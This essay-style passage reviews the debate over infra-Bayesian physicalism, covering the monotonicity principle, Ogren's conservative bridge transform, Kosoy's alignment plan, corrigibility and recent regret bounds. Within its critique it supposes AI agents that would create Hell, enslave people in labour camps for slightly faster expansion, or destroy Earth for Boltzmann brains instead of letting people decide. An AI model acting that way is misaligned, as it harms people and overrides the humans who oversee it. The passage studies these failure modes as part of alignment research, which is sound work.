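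Suppose, for example, that n identical tortures have a badness of 100√n and the ice cream is worth 1. The first torture adds 100 to the badness, but if a trillion copies already exist, the next one adds only 0.00005. If badness were proportional to n, the next torture would still add 100, and the agent would refuse.

Matolcsi defends his assumption by asking whether a simulated torture becomes twice as bad if the computer checks every step by doing it twice, or if it has wider wires. It seems hard to say yes, and he reports that most people he asked agreed with him. Kosoy goes further. In IBP the number of identical copies makes no difference, and she thinks, for similar reasons, that this number isn't even well defined. Matolcsi grants that insisting two identical tortures are twice as bad as one would avoid the problem, though IBP would then need reworking.

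Matolcsi wrote that this was the only assumption he needed, but the argument uses two more. One is that the agent cares about things it never observes. In ordinary infra-Bayesianism the loss depends only on actions and observations, so torture inside a quark would not count. The other is that every law the agent considers leaves open what happens inside quarks. Kosoy made this second point in her reply under the post, where she wrote that the monotonicity principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. IBP assumes this because hypotheses then behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectures that learning depends on this good behaviour, but said that nobody knows yet whether it does.

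Her point weakens the April argument a good deal. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over laws, and its expected loss is then the average of the worst cases under each law. If the prior gives 2% of its weight to a law that rules out hidden tortures, the first torture adds at least 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the expected loss, which is more than the ice cream is worth. No observation could teach the agent such a law, so the prior would have to include it from the start, but its weight could be small. The IBP of 2021 doesn't allow this solution, because every hypothesis allows hidden programs. The objection is therefore much stronger against IBP than against infra-Bayesianism as a whole.

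Kosoy also repeated that she was not calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that came to her mind, and she mentioned other ideas for explaining or avoiding the principle. One commenter worried that an agent that always assumes the worst would do horrible things because they would still be an improvement. The reply was that the agent soon learns, for example, that the chair in the room is not broken, and then has no reason to break it. The problem concerns only bad things that could be happening unseen.

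Another commenter suggested that Murphy should push everything towards the value of a completely randomized environment rather than that of the worst possible one. Random changes make most environments worse, but they would improve a minefield or a world carefully designed to cause suffering. With this change, the agent would understand that a Hell takes effort to maintain. But a Murphy who sometimes helps no longer gives the agent an upper bound on its loss. The commenter did not know how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

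### Hell at the price of a Heaven

In the February review, Matolcsi had argued more bluntly that an IBP agent would create Hell and torment people for eons if it got an ice cream out of it. The best defence he had heard from Kosoy was that the universe we can reach is probably finite, so a Hell would take up room that could have held a Heaven. That gives the agent a reason not to build a Hell even if it doesn't count the torments as bad.

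This gives the agent a reason to avoid the Hell, but only because of the Heaven it displaces. The agent would be equally averse to a mild Hell and a terrible one of the same size. Matolcsi's first answer is that an IBP agent would have no objection to enslaving everyone on Earth in labour camps if this let it launch its self-copying space probes slightly sooner. The probes would reach a bit more of the universe, which the agent could fill with happy computations billions of years later, and it would give up only a better life for the people on one planet.

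His second answer is that the agent may come to give up less by simulating suffering, because another standard utopia adds little once the agent has simulated most ordinary pleasures. It may then notice that it has never simulated the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber, or the pleasure that the Marquis de Sade got from torturing people. As a possible fix, Matolcsi considers counting the whole episode as one computation with a value of zero, so that the torturer's pleasure adds nothing. But he does not trust anyone to think of every such case. He would rather have an AI that kills everybody to make paperclips than one for which nothing can be worse than non-existence.

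Kosoy and Appel were more optimistic in 2021. They argued that if an AI learned a user's values and then acted on them under the monotonicity principle, the result would be close to the best one for the user in all probable scenarios. They accepted that the AI might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but said that something else must already have gone terribly wrong by then. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though they saw little incentive for this unless it served several users. It might then give Alice a world that she likes and in which terrible things happen to Bob. They warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures. The labour camps seem to be one, since they require only a small gain elsewhere, not a choice between catastrophes or the creation of separate worlds.

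About a year after publishing IBP, Kosoy called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and said that every solution she knew required biting "a strange philosophical bullet". One possibility she had listed was that humans are not physicalist agents. Another was that people are confused when they think Hell is worse than death, perhaps because someone in Hell has no experiences.

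Matolcsi called IBP a failed framework because he thought nobody could remove the principle without changing the whole framework. He also rejected IBP as an account of how people should use Occam's razor, because he thought that some experiences are bad and that a theory of simplicity shouldn't require him to change his mind about that. He did not look deeply into Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's alignment plan, because it would put an IBP agent in charge of the universe.

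Matolcsi advised newcomers to work on the same questions without infra-Bayesianism, since the monotonicity principle comes mostly from infra-Bayesianism's special features. Kosoy had already argued that this would not work, because if the agent has a single probability distribution over the outputs of programs, the test for whether the universe runs a program fails, and nearly every program counts as running all the time.

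### Ogren's conservative version

At the end of his review, Matolcsi hoped that someone would write a follow-up in one or two years, and asked whether an alternative to IBP without the monotonicity principle would exist by then. On 2 April 2025, Kosoy's spouse Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which offers one. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics.

The change concerns the bridge transform, the step that turns beliefs about physics and program outputs into beliefs about which programs run. Suppose a list gives an answer for every program. Any history of the physical universe is compatible with only some of the possible lists. The universe has computed 7 × 9 if all the compatible lists give 63. If some give 42 instead, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so the universe has not computed it. Fewer programs are therefore running when more lists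 are compatible with the history.

The original transform, which Ogren calls liberal, includes every way of matching histories with lists that is consistent with the hypothesis. These always include one where only one list remains and every program runs. The new, conservative transform starts from the cases where as many lists remain as the hypothesis allows, then adds only what is necessary to make the result a proper hypothesis. The agent can now believe that a program is not running. If it believes this about the torture in the ice cream example, its loss is 0.5 if it refuses and 0.8 if it accepts, so it refuses.

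Kosoy and Appel considered nearly the same repair in 2021. They called it an easy way out of the principle and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn, because it loses a property they called refinement. With the liberal transform, which has this property, a more precise hypothesis never adds possibilities that a vaguer one excluded. Ogren shows in a footnote that the conservative transform lacks this property. For example, a program might have two possible outputs, 1 and 2, in a universe with only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is certainly not running. If it learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, because in IBP nobody can know a result unless something has computed it.

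This seems a serious problem. Suppose running the program gives a loss of 1 and not running it gives a loss of 0. The worst-case loss is then 0 under the vague hypothesis and 1 under the more precise one. In ordinary infra-Bayesianism, a more precise hypothesis cannot have a higher worst-case loss, because a smaller credal set gives Murphy fewer options. With the conservative transform, the worst-case loss that an agent calculates from a vague hypothesis may be too low.

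Ogren does show that the new hypotheses are well behaved in other ways. For example, mixing two of them gives another hypothesis of the same kind, and applying the transform a second time changes nothing. He considers monotonicity resolved and says that the biggest hole in IBP is now the lack of a learning theory. Nobody has defined regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, let alone proved bounds on it, so it is still unclear how much harm the loss of refinement does. The new version answers Matolcsi's complaint that an IBP agent cannot give any computation a negative value, but nobody has yet shown that an agent which can do so can also learn.

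Ogren describes one way the two may conflict. An agent that counts some computations as bad will avoid running detailed simulations of suffering people, even when it could learn something from the simulations. Rough estimates are often enough, just as a person can tell that an experience would be unpleasant without going through it. But Ogren thinks too much caution might interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent may have to stop worrying about such simulations as long as it runs them on a single trusted computer.

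## Whether a theory of ideal agents helps to align real AI

Matolcsi's broadest concern is that even a finished theory of ideal agents might be of little use to people who have to align a real AI. This concern applies whether or not anyone can repair IBP. Two months after his review, Kosoy (2023) explained in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* why she disagrees. The agenda is her programme to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and base AI alignment on it. Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the agenda, and she complains that people often mistake it for the whole.

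With a theory of ideal agents, researchers could describe an AI design in a mathematical model and prove that it is aligned in that model. The proof would be only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but researchers could concentrate on checking those instead of every step of a long informal argument. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. She thinks experiments cannot replace the theory, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether a result will carry over to larger models or different algorithms. She also expects the theory to be of some use even if nobody calculates anything with it, just as engineers reason better about engines if they know what heat and entropy are.

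Another of Kosoy's arguments concerns any ability of intelligent agents that people don't understand. If an AI lacks the ability, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If it has the ability and nobody knows why, it is probably unaligned, because alignment is unlikely to happen by chance. The first half of the argument assumes that the AI's job is to protect humanity, and Matolcsi would rather give AI more limited jobs. The second half assumes that people cannot align a mind without a theory of how it works.

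### Kasparov and Napoleon

Matolcsi used chess to explain how a theory of ideal agents could apply to messy, real ones. Nobody can predict Garry Kasparov's moves from his neurons, or those of the chess program AlphaZero from its neural network. But both roughly approximate minimax, an algorithm that follows every line of play to the end of the game and assumes that each side plays its best. No computer could run minimax on all of chess, but the algorithm is simple enough to prove things about. One can prove that a minimax player never falls for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate that catches beginners, and then expect the same of Kasparov and AlphaZero.

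Matolcsi more or less accepts that capable agents approximate ideal ones, but he doubts that they will do so closely enough by the time they become dangerous. He imagines the first AI that could defeat humanity as about as capable as Napoleon and Edward Teller (a physicist who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb) combined, with an immense ability to copy itself. Napoleon pursued his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he learned something new. In that weak sense he approximated a Bayesian agent, or perhaps an infra-Bayesian one, since people do prepare for the worst. But knowing which of the two he resembled would not have helped the British generals to predict his movements, or his schoolteacher to raise him as a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expects the AI to be a similar but alien jumble of rules of thumb.

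The chess example works partly because the scholar's mate is so easy to spot that every strong player sees it coming. Minimax poorly predicts a beginner's moves, and we only know that Kasparov is not a beginner from watching him play. Using minimax also requires knowing the player's goal. The rules of chess define winning, but people are unsure what an AI's goal is.

The Napoleon example has its own weakness. The teacher could manage without a theory because teachers have been children themselves and have seen many others grow up. Nobody has that kind of experience with an alien mind, so even a rough theory might be more useful there. The teacher also could not choose how Napoleon's brain worked, whereas Kosoy hopes that people will build AI on principles they understand.

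Matolcsi thought this would take too long, because he expected opaque training methods to produce a transformative AI first. He said he would be profoundly surprised if whatever replaced deep learning turned out to be nice and understandable. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will come in time.

The theory might also apply to deep learning. Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn roughly as her theory would recommend, by favouring hypotheses that are simple and usable with limited computing power. She gives this research low priority because many academics already do it and a breakthrough might make AI much more capable. Matolcsi supports seeking a better mathematical understanding of deep learning, but he guesses that it would look very different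 from a theory of ideal agents, as he thinks a successful theory of the human brain would.

### Inferring values or accepting correction

Kosoy's example of how the theory could lead to an aligned AI is Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue it better than the user could. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would find all the agents, pick out the user among them, and infer the user's values. It would then choose the policy with the best average result across the hypotheses, judging the result under each hypothesis by the values it inferred for the user there.

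IBP is supposed to establish which programs the universe runs, but the AI must also decide which of those programs are agents. Kosoy proposes looking for a goal and a set of beliefs that explain a program's behaviour without being contrived. A rock's behaviour could be explained by the goal of doing exactly what it does, but describing that goal takes about as much information as describing the behaviour, so the explanation isn't evidence that the rock is an agent.

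To explain how the AI could identify its user, Kosoy imagines it waking up in a room with one person, who sees everything it writes and whom it watches through a camera. The AI and this person affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do. The AI would infer the user's values only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants.

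These steps are still informal, and some of them look hard. Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an exact AIXI agent almost completely determines its goal. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold. The goals of real people, whose behaviour is far from perfect, should be harder to infer.

The AI also has to share the user's beliefs about the world, at least at the start. Kosoy conjectures that two IBP agents in the same universe reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and see mostly the same evidence. The same is not true of agents like AIXI. If one such agent, Alice, is much more influential than another, Bob, she has more reason than he does to suspect that someone is simulating her to manipulate her. In IBP, a simulation of Alice that includes Bob in enough detail counts as running Bob too, so he should take that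 possibility about as seriously as she does.

Kosoy plans to finish most of the theory of agents before she gives Physicalist Superimitation much attention. Then she would prove things about an unrealistic toy model, make its assumptions more realistic step by step, and only then build anything. She also thinks the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this particular plan, so the agenda could still be worthwhile if the plan failed.

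Matolcsi objects to the whole approach because he does not want an AI to guess his values and then maximize them. He isn't convinced that his values are coherent enough for this, and he distrusts any AI that tries to maximize anything. He would prefer a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it and has fairly short-term, local goals. Suppose an AI discovers that random fluctuations will produce conscious brains, called Boltzmann brains, after the universe has died out, and that there are good philosophical reasons to care about them. Matolcsi would like the AI to explain this to people and let them decide what to do, rather than destroy the Earth for the sake of the brains.

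In conversations with Matolcsi, Kosoy sometimes answered worries of this kind with physics, for example by saying that quantum mechanics doesn't seem to allow Boltzmann brains. She also told him that such arguments might be completely wrong, and that "working out the math is usually a better method" than philosophical hand-waving. Matolcsi found this reasonable but suspected that nobody would ever understand all such questions well enough for him to trust switching on the AI, because there could always be another discovery that no human had imagined. As he understood her plan, she wanted guarantees that would hold in every scenario, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could get them for an AI that maximizes predetermined values.

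Kosoy is fairly pessimistic about corrigibility. She doesn't consider it a very natural concept, so she thinks it is hard to define mathematically and therefore hard to build, although some weak versions may be feasible. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of her brief posts, she says that aligning a full superintelligence is easier than aligning one confined to narrow tasks. Before trusting a superintelligence, she would want a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had passed tests in computer experiments and against other sciences.

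Kosoy also answers the objection that humans have no coherent values. Anyone who calls an AI good or safe, she argues, assumes that people have values, at least approximately. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun, but astronomers can still talk about its centre of mass. This seems a fair reply to someone who denies that people have values at all, but it does little to answer Matolcsi's worry. A small error about the Sun's centre stays small, while a powerful AI that maximizes a slightly wrong version of someone's values could cause a disaster. Someone may also have clear values about everyday life and none yet about Boltzmann brains. However, Matolcsi admits that corrigibility has its own problems and inconsistencies, and he offers no plan for achieving it.

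### The bounds of 2024 and 2025

Matolcsi wanted a follow-up to his review to cover an alternative to IBP, which Ogren has since supplied. He also wanted it to report whether there were more results that felt like satisfactory answers, and whether anyone understood performance guarantees in general environments better. There has been clear progress on guarantees.

Kosoy's work on linear infra-Bayesian bandits grew out of her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies agents that face the same choice in every round. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average total number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, and so is the average traffic on the third road. The split between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. A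 law can fix the two averages and leave the split to Murphy.

Suppose the light on the beach road is green for 30 seconds and then red for 30. Half the drivers meet a red light and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average wait across all drivers is 7.5 seconds. If the light on the cinema road is green for 30 seconds and red for 60, the average wait there is 20 seconds, so Murphy sends everybody to the cinema. The city could then keep the beach road on red for longer without making the worst case any worse, and traffic on the third road would benefit. The best settings therefore make the average wait the same on both roads.

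The city has to learn the two averages as it goes. Kosoy proved that the regret of her algorithm over N days grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per day is therefore about ten times smaller after a hundred times as many days. Regret is measured here against the best result the city could guarantee if it knew the averages, which may be much worse than the best it could have done with hindsight.

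Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, developed the general theory they had announced in April 2025. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient from ordinary learning theory. This is roughly how much an agent may lose per round, even if it chooses its actions well, because it cannot yet tell the true law from its current forecast. The coefficient is written d(ε), where ε is the size of the difference that the agent may fail to notice. Over T rounds, the regret is at most 2T·d(ε) plus terms for forecast errors, and ε shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

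If d(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough forecasts are possible, the regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound. The exact rate is less certain. For example, when d(ε) is proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows like T^¾ and the lower bound like √T. For a million rounds, T^¾ is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000.

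The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market. Each law has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever the law rules them out. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds went on violating the true law, its bettor would keep winning and end up with more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible. If a single round can add at most 1 to the total error, then with a million laws there is at least a 99% chance that the total stays below about 19, however many rounds there are.

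Another bettor always bets on low rewards, because a forecast can agree with the true law and still be too optimistic. Suppose the law guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 and the real average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 doesn't violate the law, but an agent that relies on it will get less than it expects every time.

Garrabrant induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, also uses a market of this kind. Kosoy found it encouraging that the two theories fit together, since both came from thinking about calculations nobody has done yet. The connection is some evidence that the mathematics is natural, but not evidence about how closely real AI will resemble it.

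Appel and Kosoy also applied their theory to worlds with S states and A actions, in which the agent plays T episodes of H steps each. They bounded the regret by about H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Other researchers had already studied this problem as a game against an unknown opponent, and their bound grew as the ⅔ power of T. This improvement is perhaps the closest so far to an external result in Matolcsi's sense, because people cared about the problem before infra-Bayesianism existed.

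The numbers are still discouraging for real AI. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put both bounds on the same scale of rewards, the new bound is better than the old one only when T is greater than S⁷A. For ten states and two actions, that means more than 20 million episodes. If each episode has ten steps, the new bound exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 200,000 episodes, so it is no help until then. Kosoy had pointed out in 2023 that any serious model of the world has an enormous number of states. Twenty objects with two states each give more than a million, which makes S³ about 10¹⁸.

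Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve a bound of this type. In their setting, every episode starts over, so no mistake is permanent. The hot-stove objection also stands, because an agent that is doing better than the worst case can still give up that advantage without incurring any regret. The guarantees are much more precise than those of 2023, but they do not yet cover the general environments that Matolcsi asked about.

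Kosoy returned to Matolcsi's question about satisfactory answers in a later comment on her article, where she listed several new pieces of work. Gergely Szűcs used IBP to interpret quantum mechanics, and Hanna Gabor wrote about how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain with each other. Kosoy considered bargaining the most promising approach to worlds with several agents at the time. She was looking for a way to describe complicated worlds compactly enough for an agent to learn them, and called that problem "still very much open".

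### Newcomers and the agenda since

Matolcsi came to infra-Bayesianism because he was a pure mathematician and it was the most mathematical alignment research he could find. In retrospect he felt he had been looking for problems that suited his skills, and he suspected that many other newcomers were making the same mistake. He advised anyone who still insisted on studying infra-Bayesianism to wait for a more readable textbook, which he had heard might appear within months. Kosoy wants more people to join and says there are more problems ready to work on than researchers available.

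The theory is now easier for newcomers to learn. Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their founding posts as an introduction, partly because the notation is obsolete. Gelb's 2025 series starts with what goes wrong for an ordinary Bayesian and works through small cases like the blackmailer's letter about termites. Recorded talks by Kosoy are also available, though *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* leaves out IBP, whose questions had interested Matolcsi most. But Matolcsi's main reason for discouraging people was that he doubted the theory would prove useful.

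The agenda remains a very small project. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for her group, which consisted of herself and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The request raised no money. She was still taking on students in January 2026, when she called for applications. The funding request describes Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for an alignment method. Its three main areas of research include how learners can exploit the way the world is built up from parts, which might also explain why deep learning works. They also include worlds with several agents, the only area for which she mentions infra-Bayesianism.

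The remaining area is metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the results as well as act in the world. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so such an agent could experiment with programs fairly safely and use the results to decide which irreversible actions are worth the risk, which would be a first step toward solving the problem of traps.
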